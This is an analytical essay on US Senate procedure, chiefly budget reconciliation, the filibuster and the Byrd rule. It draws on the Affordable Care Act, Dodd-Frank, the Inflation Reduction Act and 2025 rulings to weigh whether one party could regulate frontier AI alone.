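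Republicans responded by keeping the mandate but removing the penalty. Their new text replaced "$695" with "$0" (Congressional Record, 2015). Mike Enzi, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, described this in debate as a way round the ruling (Congressional Record, *Restoring Americans' Healthcare Freedom Reconciliation Act of 2015*, 2015). The parliamentarian allowed it less than a month after rejecting outright repeal, reasoning that Congress had adjusted penalties through reconciliation before and that the mandate would still exist. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, compared the result to "having speed limits but not fines for violating". The Senate passed the bill by 52 to 47 (EY, 2016), and Obama vetoed it.

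In 2017 Republicans held the presidency, the House and 52 Senate seats, so they tried again. This time they also wanted to loosen the rules for insurers. In July the parliamentarian advised against a provision that would have made it easier for states to waive some of the Act's requirements, according to *Democrats Cripple A Key Mechanism To Lower Premiums In Republican Healthcare Bill* (2017), an article on the partisan site PoliticusUSA. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, had argued that the presiding officer did not have to follow her advice, but Republican leaders chose not to test the argument.

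The last repeal bill the Senate voted on that year would have kept most of the Act but removed the mandate's penalty. It failed on 28 July by 49 votes to 51, because three Republicans, Susan Collins, John McCain and Lisa Murkowski, voted with the Democrats. One more vote in favour would have produced a tie, which Vice President Mike Pence could have broken. Republicans tried again with another bill in September but dropped it without a floor vote.

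In December the same Republican majority put the $0 penalty into its tax law, the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, and this time it passed. Federal law still requires most people to hold insurance, but since 2019 it has imposed no penalty on those who do not. The Supreme Court threw out a challenge to the mandate in 2021, partly because the government could no longer enforce it against the people suing. The change may not have been quite the same as repeal, since some people probably buy insurance simply because the law tells them to. Gould still considers the two so similar that allowing one and forbidding the other put form over substance.

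A simple majority could therefore remove the reason most people had to obey the mandate, even though it could not repeal the mandate itself. This worked because the mandate depended on a single monetary penalty. The duty to accept every applicant did not depend on that penalty, and it survived 2017. If a limit on frontier AI passed with 60 votes but relied entirely on fines, a later majority of 50 might be able to make it ineffective in the same way. Wyden warned that environmental laws could be vulnerable to this, although the penalty in his example, unlike the mandate's, would not necessarily be in the tax code. An AI law would be less vulnerable if an agency could also refuse a licence, or a court could order a company to stop a training run.

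A majority can also use reconciliation to make a law stricter. The 2010 reconciliation bill raised the Affordable Care Act's penalty for larger employers from $750 per worker to $2,000. Supporters of AI limits might accept a modest fine to reach 60 votes and raise it later with 50, if the underlying duty was already law.

### Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 tightened regulation of banks and other financial companies after the 2008 crisis. It was almost entirely regulatory, and Democrats passed it as an ordinary bill. Of the seven one-party laws on Curry and Lee's list, it is the only one Congress passed without an expedited procedure.

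Democrats were close enough to 60 votes that they needed only a few Republicans to pass Dodd-Frank. In May 2010 the Senate passed its first version of the bill by 59 to 39, with four Republicans voting for it and two Democrats against. Roll Call's *Senate Hands Reid Major Win on Wall Street Reform Bill* (2010) reports that the bill had only narrowly cleared two hurdles that required 60 votes.

The vote on the final version, agreed by House and Senate negotiators, was just as close. The motion to end debate on 15 July got exactly the 60 votes it needed, with 38 against, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00206*. Charles Grassley of Iowa had supported the bill in May but no longer did. Courthouse News counted 57 Democrats and three Republicans, Brown, Collins and Snowe, in favour on final passage. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate passes sweeping financial overhaul legislation*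 reported that Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, voted no because he thought the bill was too weak. Strengthening it to win him back might have lost one of the three Republicans.

The most useful part of Dodd-Frank for comparison is how it treats large financial companies that are not banks. It set up a council of regulators that can decide a company's collapse would threaten the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, then supervises that company, which has to meet stricter standards, as Senator John Kerry explained in the Congressional Record (2010). Congress wrote the test into the statute and left the council to apply it to particular companies.

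A law on frontier AI would probably need a similar arrangement. Congress would have to describe the danger and give a public body the power to decide which models or developers the rules covered and what they had to do. Leaving individual decisions to regulators would be especially useful in AI, because a threshold that picks out the most capable models one year may cover ordinary ones soon afterwards. Very little of this is budgetary, so a party could hardly create a council with these powers through a tax bill. Congress created one in 2010 through Dodd-Frank, which passed the Senate with 60 votes.

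Congress would probably have to build more of an AI regulator from scratch than it did for Dodd-Frank. The Federal Reserve had already supervised banks for decades, and Congress could extend that work. Dodd-Frank also followed a crisis in which millions of Americans lost their jobs or homes, and even then only three Republican senators voted for the final bill. Supporters of AI limits generally want them in place before a disaster, when Republican votes may be even harder to win.

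The negotiators on Dodd-Frank had included a $19 billion levy on large banks to pay for the law's costs, but they removed it at the end of June. Packham, in *Senate passes Dodd-Frank reform*, gives Senator Brown's doubts as one of the main reasons. Brown, whose vote Democrats needed, accepted new regulators and stricter standards but would not accept a tax, though a tax was the part of the bill best suited to reconciliation. A party that relies on tax bills to regulate AI may therefore run into objections that an ordinary regulatory bill would avoid.

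### Whether regulation needs 60 seats

The two laws suggest that a party needs about 60 Senate seats to impose substantial new regulation on an industry over the other party's opposition. Democrats had exactly 60 when they passed the regulatory core of the Affordable Care Act. They had slightly fewer for Dodd-Frank and passed it with the help of Republican votes. Since the 1970s, neither party has held 60 seats for longer than the few months Democrats did in 2009 and early 2010.

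The figure is a rough guide because it comes from only two laws, both passed by the same Congress. But the filibuster explains it, which gives it more support than two cases alone would. The caucus of 56 that Democrats will have in January 2027 would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Four Republicans supported Dodd-Frank in May 2010, but fewer did in July.

Even with 60 Senate seats, a party has to stay united. The emissions cap failed in the same Senate because Democrats disagreed about it. On health care they held together through months of bargaining, which is probably the best support the Affordable Care Act gives to the idea that polarization can help a cause. But they also needed all 60 votes to pass new regulation. A few weeks later there were 59 Democrats, who were just as determined but could not have passed the same bill, so they had to rely on the text the Senate had already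 approved.

People who think a smaller majority could regulate AI can reasonably reply that a penalty written as a tax can achieve some of what a rule would. Their best example is the individual mandate, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2012 as a tax on people without insurance. A party with 50 senators might have achieved much the same effect by passing the tax without the duty to have insurance. Gould thinks Congress can often approximate a mandate this way, and the 2022 methane charge did something similar for gas leaks.

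Using a tax in place of a rule lets 50 senators do some of what would otherwise take 60, but how much depends on the rule. A tax works reasonably well when the government mainly wants fewer people to do something and can tolerate those who pay and carry on, as Congress could with people who went without insurance. It would be much harder to accept a developer paying the tax and training a model that the law was meant to prevent, and the richest AI companies could afford a very large bill. A tax is also a poor substitute for a regulator's judgement. The council created by Dodd-Frank can examine a particular company and place it under closer supervision, whereas a tax applies only to what Congress defined in advance.

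## Models and counts of many laws: how often one party wins alone

Besides studying individual laws, political scientists have modeled how votes in Congress add up and counted the outcomes of hundreds of proposals.

### The senator whose vote decides

The best-known model comes from Krehbiel's 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*, which is about gridlock, by which he meant Congress's persistent failure to pass major laws that majorities seem to want. He argued that the decisive vote is usually the one that would end a filibuster or override a president's veto, rather than the one that gives a bill a simple majority.

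The model places all legislators on a line from left to right. Each wants policy to be as close as possible to his or her own position, and votes for a bill only if it would bring policy closer. Magazinnik's MIT course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, gives the order of moves. The legislator in the middle either proposes a bill or leaves current policy alone. The senator who would complete a three-fifths majority then decides whether to end debate. If the bill passes, the president signs or vetoes it, and a two-thirds majority can override a veto.

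Suppose 50 Democrats stand at even intervals from 10 to 40 on this line and 50 Republicans from 60 to 90, with current policy at 50. The president and vice president are Democrats, and their party wants to move policy left. If it needs 60 votes, it must win over ten Republicans, and the tenth most moderate Republican stands near 65. That senator already thinks current policy is too far left and will reject any bill that moves it further left. Republicans cannot move policy right either, because the tenth most moderate Democrat stands near 35. Political scientists call the range between about 35 and 65, where policy is stuck, the gridlock interval.

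If 50 votes and the vice president's tie-break are enough, Democrats need only their own members. The deciding senator is now the most moderate Democrat, at 40. Current policy is at 50, ten points to that senator's right, so he or she will accept a bill up to ten points to the left, and anything between 30 and 50 can pass.

Now suppose the parties polarize, with every Democrat moving ten points to the left and every Republican ten points to the right.

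| | Democrats at 10–40, Republicans at 60–90 | Democrats at 0–30, Republicans at 70–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that are stuck if a bill needs 60 votes | About 35 to 65 | About 25 to 75 |
| Policies that 50 Democrats could put in place of one at 50 | 30 to 50 | 10 to 50 |

When a bill needs 60 votes, polarization makes more policies impossible to change. Before the parties polarized, 60 senators would have agreed to move a policy leftward from 70, but afterwards they would not. When a bill needs 50 votes, polarization doubles the range of bills that can pass and allows more drastic ones, because the most moderate Democrat now stands at 30 and prefers anything between 10 and 50 to current policy.

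How far policy moves within that range depends on who writes the bill. Krehbiel assumes that the legislator in the middle does. When the vice president can break ties, that legislator is the most moderate Democrat. He or she would propose his or her own position, which is 40 before the shift and 30 after it. Party leaders who could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer might move policy almost to 30 before the shift and almost to 10 after it. The climate negotiations of 2022 look more like what Krehbiel assumes, since the final terms were close to what Manchin had been asking for.

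Krehbiel also argued that divided government, in which the parties split control of Congress and the presidency, has little effect on how much Congress passes. The example helps explain why. With a Republican president, Democrats would need 67 senators to override a veto, so the deciding senator would be the seventeenth most moderate Republican, who stands near 70 in the original line-up. The deciding senator on an ordinary bill was already at about 65, so the veto makes little difference. On a reconciliation bill, the deciding senator moves from 40 to 70, and Democrats can no longer pass the bill alone.

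The position of current policy also matters. If it stood at 90, the senator at 65 would accept a move to about 40, and a large change could pass with 60 votes even in a polarized Senate. Current policy can drift towards the end of the line without a vote, because a law that suited most senators when AI systems were weak may look reckless to them when the systems are much stronger. On this model, limits on frontier AI could then win Republican votes. But senators would have to agree that the risk had grown, and they may not if the parties have already taken sides on it.

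Magazinnik lists the model's main simplifications: it has a single dimension and leaves out parties, interest groups and pork (local benefits that leaders hand out in return for votes). The Inflation Reduction Act involved all three. Manchin won oil leases and money for hydrogen, which are hard to place on a line between weak and strong climate policy. Such trades can secure votes that the model treats as unobtainable. The model is much more useful for showing why the voting rule changes the effect of polarization than for predicting a particular deal.

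### What became of 312 party priorities

If Krehbiel is right, most laws should pass with large majorities drawn from both parties, and they do. Curry and Lee report that over the past 50 years, bills that became law won an average of 77 Senate votes. The average is the same for the important laws listed by the political scientist David Mayhew.

These averages leave out everything that failed. *Polarized We Govern?* (Binder 2014) includes the failures. Binder treated the issues in the New York Times's unsigned editorials as the national agenda, kept those with at least four editorials in a two-year Congress, and checked whether Congress and the president had acted on each. Deadlock became more common between 1947 and 2012. In 2011–12, under divided government, 71 per cent of these issues ended unresolved, tying 1999–2000 for the highest share in the period. In 2009–10, when Democrats held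 the House, Senate and presidency and briefly had 60 senators, the share was nearly 30 percentage points lower, although climate, immigration and gun control were still among the failures.

Her figures for 2001–02 suggest that a disaster can prompt Congress to act. Eight of the 35 major issues in that Congress arose directly from the September 11 attacks, and Congress and the president acted on all eight. In terms of Krehbiel's model, the attacks left existing policy far from what almost every legislator now wanted.

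In Binder's data, Congress deadlocked on about 54 per cent of the issues that the newspaper raised only once, against about 43 per cent of those it raised five or more times. This is the opposite of what we would expect under the theory that the parties cooperate best when few people are watching, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and much of the period came before today's polarization. Many of the obscure issues probably failed because hardly anyone in Congress cared about them.

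Curry and Lee's count bears more directly on one-party lawmaking because it starts from what majority parties wanted. They read the opening speeches of every House Speaker and Senate majority leader, and examined the bills in the numbered slots that each chamber reserves for its leaders, H.R. 1 to 10 in the House and S. 1 to 5 in the Senate. This gave them 312 priorities from 1985 to 2024. They wrote a legislative history of each and recorded whether it led to a law and, if so, how the majority got it passed.

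Congress passed laws on 152 of the 312. In 54 per cent of these successes, the majority began with a partisan proposal and then backed down on the contentious parts to win minority votes. In 33 per cent it sought broad support from the start, and in 8 per cent it traded some of its own priorities for some of the minority's. Only 14 per cent were steamrolls, Curry and Lee's term for laws that the majority passes over strong minority opposition without significant concessions. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the majority sometimes took more than one path to the same law.

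Fourteen per cent of 152 is about 21 laws in 40 years, or roughly one per Congress. It is 7 per cent of all the priorities. Five of the 20 Congresses had no steamrolls. Curry and Lee found no trend in one-party wins as a share of successes, even though the parties moved apart. This counts against the view that polarization has a large effect on such wins in either direction.

Seven per cent would be too low an estimate for a party with a trifecta, because most of the 312 priorities date from years of divided government. In *One Obstacle among Many*, Curry and Lee (2022) counted 69 priorities from periods of unified control through 2020. Adding the Congress of 2021–22 would bring the total to a little over 80. Even if all 21 or so steamrolls came from those periods, parties in full control would have won that way on only about a quarter of their priorities.

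In the years to 2020, parties with unified control got most of what they wanted on 35 per cent of their priorities and some of it on 22 per cent. On the other 43 per cent they passed nothing. Under divided government, clear wins fell to 15 per cent. The small rise in failures, to 51 per cent, was not statistically significant. Krehbiel therefore seems roughly right about the amount of legislation, but unified control makes much more difference to whether the majority gets most of what it wants.

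Curry and Lee found that, under unified control, the filibuster accounted for a third of the failed proposals and disagreement within the majority party accounted for the rest. Every party in full control failed on at least one of its top priorities because its own members disagreed. For example, Democrats never brought President Clinton's health reform to a vote in either chamber in 1993–94, and Republicans in 2005–06 could not agree on a plan to add private investment accounts to Social Security, the public pension system.

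If a party's own divisions stop more of its priorities than the filibuster does, a more united party should win more often, which gives some support to the view that polarization helps a cause. Yet the overall failure rate rose slightly between 1985 and 2020. Parties were more cohesive in that period than before, but Curry and Lee argue that scholars overstate how much party members agree.

How many failed bills are attributed to the filibuster rather than to party disunity depends partly on how researchers classify bills that faced both problems. Curry and Lee attribute the failure of the 2009–10 climate bill to Democratic disunity, since the party had 59 or 60 senators for much of that time and still needed Republicans. But those divisions mattered so much because the bill needed 60 votes. Under a simple-majority rule, Harry Reid could have lost eight of 58 Democrats and still passed it.

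### The party-line laws since 2009

Curry and Lee list seven cases between 2009 and 2025 in which the majority won a clear policy victory on a party-line vote. All seven happened under unified party control, and six used an expedited procedure that avoids the filibuster.

| Law | Party | Route through the Senate | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Democrats | 60 votes, then reconciliation for changes | Insurance rules and subsidies |
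| Dodd-Frank Act | Democrats | 60 votes | Financial regulation |
| Repeals of Obama-era rules | Republicans | Congressional Review Act | Removal of regulations |
| Tax Cuts and Jobs Act | Republicans | Reconciliation | Tax cuts |
| American Rescue Plan | Democrats | Reconciliation | Pandemic relief |
| Inflation Reduction Act | Democrats | Reconciliation | Energy subsidies, health care and taxes |
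| One Big Beautiful Bill Act | Republicans | Reconciliation | Tax cuts and spending changes |

The Congressional Review Act lets a simple majority cancel regulations that agencies have recently issued, and Curry and Lee count 14 separate repeals under it as one case. They leave the 2009 economic stimulus off the list, though they describe it as a one-party law. It was an ordinary bill that passed the Senate with three Republican votes, as many as Dodd-Frank had in the end, so there is a good argument for including it, which would make eight cases, six of them expedited. The list also predates a $70 billion reconciliation bill, mostly for immigration, that the House passed in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *What Exactly Has This Republican Congress Achieved?* (2026).

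The content of these laws is more relevant to AI than their number. Four of the seven are tax and spending laws, and the repeals only removed regulation. Only the Affordable Care Act and Dodd-Frank, which both needed 60 Senate votes, created extensive new duties for private companies. No party has imposed comparable duties alone since, though the methane charge of 2022 came closest.

Curry and Lee's six examples of priorities that the filibuster stopped also roughly fit the pattern one would expect if a simple majority can change taxes and spending but needs more votes to change other legal rules. Five of the six would mainly have changed such rules. Republicans failed to restrict abortion in 2005–06 and 2015–16 and to limit medical malpractice liability in 2003–04, and Democrats failed to reform immigration in 2007–08 and to raise the minimum wage in 2013–14. The sixth, a Republican prescription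 drug bill in 2001–02, was about spending, and six examples are too few to establish a proportion.

A majority could in theory pass several reconciliation bills in a two-year Congress, but it very rarely passes more than one. Curry and Lee take this as a sign of how hard it is for a party to agree on such a package. An AI tax would therefore have to compete with the party's other promises for a place in a single large bill, and it would need support from senators who might care far more about health care or tax rates.

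Curry and Lee think Congress should steamroll as little as possible. They argue that when it does, only one party helps define the problem, and that at least half of the seven cases led to sustained campaigns for repeal. Supporters of AI limits might answer that if sixty senators will not agree to any limit, a one-sided law that might not last should be compared with no law.

### Whether change has become rarer but larger

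Polarization could reduce the number of laws without reducing policy change if the laws that passed were bigger. Brock and Mallinson (2024), in *Measuring the stasis*, tested this idea with data on the federal budget and public laws. They started from punctuated equilibrium theory, which holds that policy usually changes little or not at all, with occasional large jumps. They expected polarization to lengthen the stable periods and make the jumps rarer.

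Their measure is kurtosis, which is high when most changes are very small and a few are very large. For example, one budget line might rise by 2 per cent in five years of a decade and fall by 2 per cent in the other five. Another might stay flat for eight years, rise by 10 per cent once and fall by 10 per cent once. The sizes of the yearly changes add up to 20 points for both lines, but the kurtosis is 1 for the first and 5 for the second. A normal bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

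Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier* describes how researchers calculated kurtosis over moving five-year windows from 1948 to 2020 and compared it with the distance between the two parties' average positions in the House. They used the year-to-year percentage change in each budget line and the number of laws passed each year, excluding symbolic ones such as those that rename a post office.

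As the theory predicted, changes in spending became more concentrated in a few large jumps as the parties moved apart, especially from the mid-1990s. In contrast, kurtosis for laws fell over the same decades, meaning that the number passed each year became less prone to sudden bursts. Brock and Mallinson conclude that polarization has exaggerated the stop-and-start pattern and pushed Congress towards fewer, higher-stakes laws.

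The evidence for the first part of that conclusion is better than for the second, because a count of laws can show that there are fewer of them but not how much each one does. Curry and Lee's figures on the length of laws help a little. The number of laws per Congress has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century, but the number of pages has not, and the Congresses of 2019–20 and 2021–22 each set a record for the total amount of legislation. Congress evidently puts more into each law than it used to, but a long law is not necessarily an important one, and many long laws are routine spending packages.

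A correlation across these decades is also weak evidence about causes. Much else changed between 1948 and 2020, and because the five-year windows overlap, those 73 years contain only 14 separate windows. Brock and Mallinson did check whether factors such as divided government could explain the pattern. But the influence may run in both directions, since Jacob, Lee and Gratton argue that gridlock and polarization cause each other.

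A large jump is not necessarily a win for one party either. In 2020 Congress authorized over $3.1 trillion of pandemic relief in four laws, more relative to the size of the economy than the 2009 stimulus and the New Deal combined. Most Democrats and Republicans supported it after each side got several of its priorities into the largest of the four. A finding that change has become rarer and larger is good news for people who hope Congress will do something substantial about AI, but it does not show whether one party could do it alone.

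### Two laws chosen because they passed

Party leaders choose their priorities with some idea of what can pass. If they expect a filibuster, they may weaken a proposal or never put it on the list. Curry and Lee acknowledge that this makes the filibuster's effect hard to measure, even though they attributed a failure to it whenever news reports showed that leaders had given up in advance. Their figures omit proposals that leaders dropped before the opening speeches. A strict AI licensing bill might well be dropped that early, in which case the figures would include neither its failure nor the reason for it.

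Counting also gives every law the same weight. The Affordable Care Act counts as one steamroll, and so does a much smaller bill passed the same way. Someone who cares about a single very important law can reasonably object that an average over 312 priorities is weak evidence about it.

More fundamentally, none of these studies compares polarized issues with other issues. Researchers could rate how far the parties disagreed on each of the 312 priorities and then compare how often the more and less polarized ones became law, separately for tax and spending bills and for regulation. Without such a comparison, researchers have to use rising polarization in Congress as a whole as a proxy for polarization on a given subject.

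People cite the Inflation Reduction Act and the Affordable Care Act precisely because they passed, so these examples can't show how often one party wins alone. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars had noticed that governments in the fastest-growing developing economies, including South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, kept tight control over workers and unions, and many concluded that this control helped growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. The apparent relationship vanished, because slow-growing countries, which earlier scholars had overlooked, repressed workers just as often.

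Health care in 2010 and climate in 2022 were both highly polarized, but those two successes alone cannot show that polarization raises a cause's chances. Bills on abortion restrictions and the minimum wage were highly polarized too, and they failed. So did the 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which was on the same issue as the 2010 law and just as partisan. The vote histories do give some independent reason to think unity helped Democrats in 2009 and 2022.

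People who cite the two laws can reply that they are making no claim about how likely such laws are to pass. Geddes's objection applies to claims about causes and frequencies, but one law is enough to refute a prediction of deadlock, regardless of how anyone chose it.

The same reasoning applies to AI. A single law that one party passed with a simple majority, and that imposed substantial new duties on an unwilling industry, would show that this is possible. Curry and Lee's list contains no such law. This doesn't prove it can't be done, because there have been few trifectas and leaders may have seen no point in trying. Whether trying would have been pointless depends on what the Senate's budget rules allow in a reconciliation bill.

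## Senate rulings: what a reconciliation bill may and may not contain

Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed the Byrd rule in October 1985. He complained that the reconciliation bill then before the Senate contained 122 items that did not belong in it, and senators adopted the rule 96 to 0. It became permanent in 1990 as section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act.

### The six tests

The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) sets out six grounds for objecting to a provision. A provision breaks the rule if it:

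1. does not change federal spending or revenue;
2. raises spending or cuts revenue when the committee responsible has missed its budget target;
3. falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it;
4. changes spending or revenue in a way that is "merely incidental" to its non-budgetary parts;
5. would increase the deficit in years after the period the bill covers, which is usually ten years or less;
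6. changes Social Security.

The Senate applies the requirement of a budget effect literally. In 2017 and 2022, senators used it to remove the names "Tax Cuts and Jobs Act" and "Inflation Reduction Act of 2022" from the two bills, because a title neither spends nor raises money. Of the 83 objections that the Senate settled on the floor between 1985 and August 2022, 43 relied on this requirement, alone or with another. Objectors won 73 of the 83. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and 60 of the 69 motions to do so failed. In 23 of those failures, at least 51 senators voted for the waiver.

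A plain prohibition usually fails because it has no budget effect. If its sponsors attach a fee or a fine, it may raise some money, and the dispute is then over whether that money is merely incidental to the prohibition.

The statute does count changes in spending or revenue that come from changing the "terms and conditions" on which the government pays out or collects money. Weil (2025) writes in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that, in practice, a provision with no significant budget effect of its own can stay in the bill if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that has one. The 2022 climate law, for example, made several clean-energy tax credits five times as large for developers who paid prevailing local wages and trained apprentices. Opponents objected that the wage condition was merely incidental, but the parliamentarian disagreed.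 Gould thinks she was right, because otherwise she would have to decide which of a tax credit's conditions was its real purpose. But developers can decline such a condition, so it is not a binding limit.

The statute gives no method for deciding when a budget effect is merely incidental. Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian since 2012, has described the question as whether a provision "is a policy change that substantially outweighs the budgetary impact of that change". This test is stricter than the rule's wording suggests. Gould points out that a budgetary share of 40 per cent of a provision's effect may be secondary but is hardly incidental. There is also no common scale for weighing dollars against, say, the right to live in a country. MacDonough's office has therefore developed rough preferences, and is more lenient when money moves directly into or out of the Treasury, when private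 parties can decline to take part, and when a provision adjusts an existing programme.

### How outsiders learn of the advice

MacDonough usually gives her advice to Senate staff in short emails, most of which never become public. The best collection is the Senate Budget Committee's *The congressional budget process* (2022), which published many of them for the first time. Gould draws heavily on it and on interviews with staff who had argued cases before her. Much of what outsiders know about the 2025 rulings comes from lists that Democrats on the committee released while they were in the minority. They had more reason to publicize Republican defeats than to mention the provisions that got through. The lists also include little of her reasoning.

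A provision that became law did not necessarily comply with the Byrd rule. The rule applies only if a senator or staff member raises it, so a provision may have survived because nobody did. MacDonough's office gives less weight to past examples that passed without a challenge.

Her office can also reverse its rulings. Until the mid-1990s it held that opening the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to oil drilling broke the rule. A new parliamentarian took over in 1995 and began to allow it, without a public explanation. In 2017 MacDonough's office allowed it again to follow precedent, but said it would probably have decided otherwise if the question were new.

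### The minimum wage and immigration

In February 2021 MacDonough advised that Democrats could not use the pandemic relief bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour over five years. She gave no reasons, though the estimated effects on the federal budget were large. One estimate that Gould cites put the added revenue from income and payroll taxes at about $40 billion a year, and another put the saving on federal benefits at $31 billion.

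Nearly all of this money would have reached the government indirectly. Employers would pay workers more, and the workers would then pay more tax and claim fewer benefits. Senate staff told Gould they thought this had counted against the proposal, as had the size of the burden on private employers. Their explanation is plausible, but they too were guessing at the reasoning.

The increase might have failed even without the ruling. Senator Bernie Sanders offered it as an amendment in March, and the motion to waive the Byrd rule failed 42–58. Since the Senate was split 50–50, at least eight members of the Democratic caucus must have voted against the motion. Some of them might have supported a smaller increase, but this one did not have a majority.

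The immigration rulings later that year are harder to explain by indirect effects or burdens on business. Democrats wanted to let about eight million immigrants become lawful permanent residents. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at about $140 billion, mainly because the new residents would qualify for federal benefits. The plan would not have required private companies to do anything.

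MacDonough rejected it as a "tremendous and enduring policy change that dwarfs its budgetary impact". Permanent residents could work in almost any job, sponsor relatives and stop fearing deportation, none of which appears in a budget estimate. She also worried that if one majority could grant legal status through reconciliation, a later one could cite the precedent to argue for taking it away from any immigrant the same way. Gould uses the term "symmetry" for the principle that one majority can use reconciliation to undo whatever another used it to do.

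A provision that involves large sums can therefore still fail. A party that wants to regulate through a budget bill needs the money to be central to what the provision does.

### The Medicare drug tax

A much more coercive measure in the Inflation Reduction Act survived. A 2003 law had barred the government from negotiating the prices of most drugs that Medicare patients buy at a pharmacy. The 2022 law requires Medicare's administrators to choose some expensive drugs without generic competition and negotiate a price for each, subject to a legal ceiling.

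A manufacturer that refuses to take part owes an excise tax on its sales of the drug. The law sets the tax through a ratio:

tax ÷ (tax + price) = the applicable percentage

The percentage starts at 65 and rises by 10 points every 90 days until it reaches 95. If P is the price and r is the percentage written as a fraction, the tax is P × r ÷ (1 − r), which grows very quickly as r approaches 1.

| Time since the company refused | Percentage in the law | Tax on a drug priced at $100 |
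|---|---|---|
| First 90 days | 65 | $186 |
| Days 91 to 180 | 75 | $300 |
| Days 181 to 270 | 85 | $567 |
| After that | 95 | $1,900 |

The tax authority later proposed a more lenient interpretation. The tax would apply only to sales for Medicare patients, and if a company charged $100 without listing the tax separately, the $100 would include the tax. The company would keep $35 at first and eventually $5. Even so, very few companies would sell a drug for long on those terms.

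A company that rejects the negotiated price can avoid the tax only by withdrawing all its drugs from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Most large manufacturers would then lose a big part of their American business.

The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, expected this tax to raise no revenue because no company would choose to pay it. The budget effect came from Medicare paying less for drugs. If Medicare buys ten million doses of a drug at $100 each and negotiates the price down to $60, federal spending falls from $1 billion to $600 million, and the government collects no tax because the manufacturer agreed to the price. The Congressional Budget Office expected negotiation to save about $100 billion over ten years. The makers of all ten drugs in the first round signed agreements in 2023.

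Gould thinks that if Congress set a tax so high that everybody changed their behaviour to avoid it, the parliamentarian might find its budget effect merely incidental, since it would raise little or nothing. He found no real case that tested this. The Medicare tax comes close, but its sponsors could point to $100 billion of savings from the programme it enforced. MacDonough probably accepted it as part of the terms on which Medicare buys drugs, but that is an inference from the result.

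### Why the drug tax passed and the minimum wage did not

The amount of money doesn't explain why drug negotiation was allowed and the immigration plan failed, because the immigration plan had the larger estimated effect. Pressure on business doesn't explain the rulings either, because drug negotiation carries a tax of up to 19 times the price of a product, a far heavier threat than a wage law normally contains.

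The best explanation is that the government itself pays for the drugs. Each dollar Medicare saves on a drug cuts federal spending by a dollar, whereas most of a dollar increase in wages goes to the worker and only a fraction reaches the federal budget, later, through taxes and benefits. The drug programme was also legally voluntary, since a manufacturer could leave Medicare and Medicaid, though that is not a very attractive option. Federal appeals courts relied on the programme being voluntary when they rejected drug companies' constitutional challenges in 2025. Employers could not have opted out of the minimum wage.

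Other parts of the bill support this explanation. Democrats wanted to penalize drug manufacturers that raised prices faster than inflation, both for Medicare and for private insurance. MacDonough accepted the penalty for Medicare and rejected it for private insurance. Democrats also wanted to cap patients' insulin costs at $35 a month, but the cap survived only for Medicare patients. Democrats had left the cap for private insurance in the bill, so Republicans had to object to it on the Senate floor. The vote to waive the rule was 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 needed, and the presiding officer struck the provision.

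These comparisons are unusually informative because the policy, the year and the parliamentarian were the same, and the cases differed mainly in who paid. The private limits would also have affected the budget, for example by changing the cost of insurance subsidies, but less directly.

A party that wanted a prohibitive tax on training certain AI models would have trouble finding a similar argument. The government buys AI services, but no federal programme spends money on frontier training runs the way Medicare spends money on drugs. A tax that deterred all such training would raise no revenue and would not reduce federal spending.

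### Taxes, fines and rules in 2025

Republicans faced the same distinctions in 2025 when they tried to loosen regulation through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Their attempt to loosen firearms regulation is particularly relevant because Congress had based that regulatory system on a tax.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 put a $200 tax on making or transferring machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles, and required owners to register them. The tax was meant as a deterrent, and in 1934 it was more than many of the weapons cost. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1937. In 2025 the House voted to remove silencers from the Act, and Senate Republicans extended the removal to short-barrelled rifles and shotguns. Supporters argued that the change belonged in a tax bill because the register existed to help collect the tax.

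MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, advised that taking these items off the register broke the Byrd rule. Republicans then left the register alone and cut the tax on the items to $0, and that version became law. A buyer still has to register a silencer but no longer pays the tax. If Gould's symmetry principle holds, a later majority could presumably raise the tax again, perhaps far above $200. It would be much harder to argue that a majority could create a new register, since MacDonough treated even this one, which had been tied to a tax for 90 years, as mainly regulatory.

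Similarly, MacDonough advised against repealing federal limits on cars' exhaust emissions, but the final law cut the fines for missing separate fuel-economy standards to $0. Senator Wyden had feared much the same for environmental laws. The fuel-economy fines were ordinary civil penalties outside the tax code, so keeping an AI law's fines out of the tax code would not by itself protect them from a later majority.

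A reconciliation bill can also cut a regulator's budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created, draws its money from the Federal Reserve up to a cap. Senate Republicans proposed cutting the cap to zero, and MacDonough advised against it. They then settled for reducing it from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 per cent, which passed. It is not obvious why a bill can cut a fine to zero but not an agency's funding. Perhaps it is because a duty still applies when the fine is gone, while an agency can do nothing without money. A majority of 50 could still take away nearly half of an AI regulator's funding if Congress had funded it in the same way.

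### Narrow targets, crimes and new powers

Three further lines of rulings would matter to anyone drafting a law about a small and unusual industry.

MacDonough's office objects to provisions that single out one organization or a handful. Republicans failed in 2017 to cut off federal money for Planned Parenthood, partly because the Congressional Budget Office found that their wording would affect no other organization. That year the office also rejected a tax change that affected only three airlines. One Senate employee told Gould that a provision aimed at three or fewer entities cannot survive, though the office has never published a threshold. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a tax on them alone could be vulnerable to the same objection. A broader tax would fall on companies that its sponsors did not want to burden.

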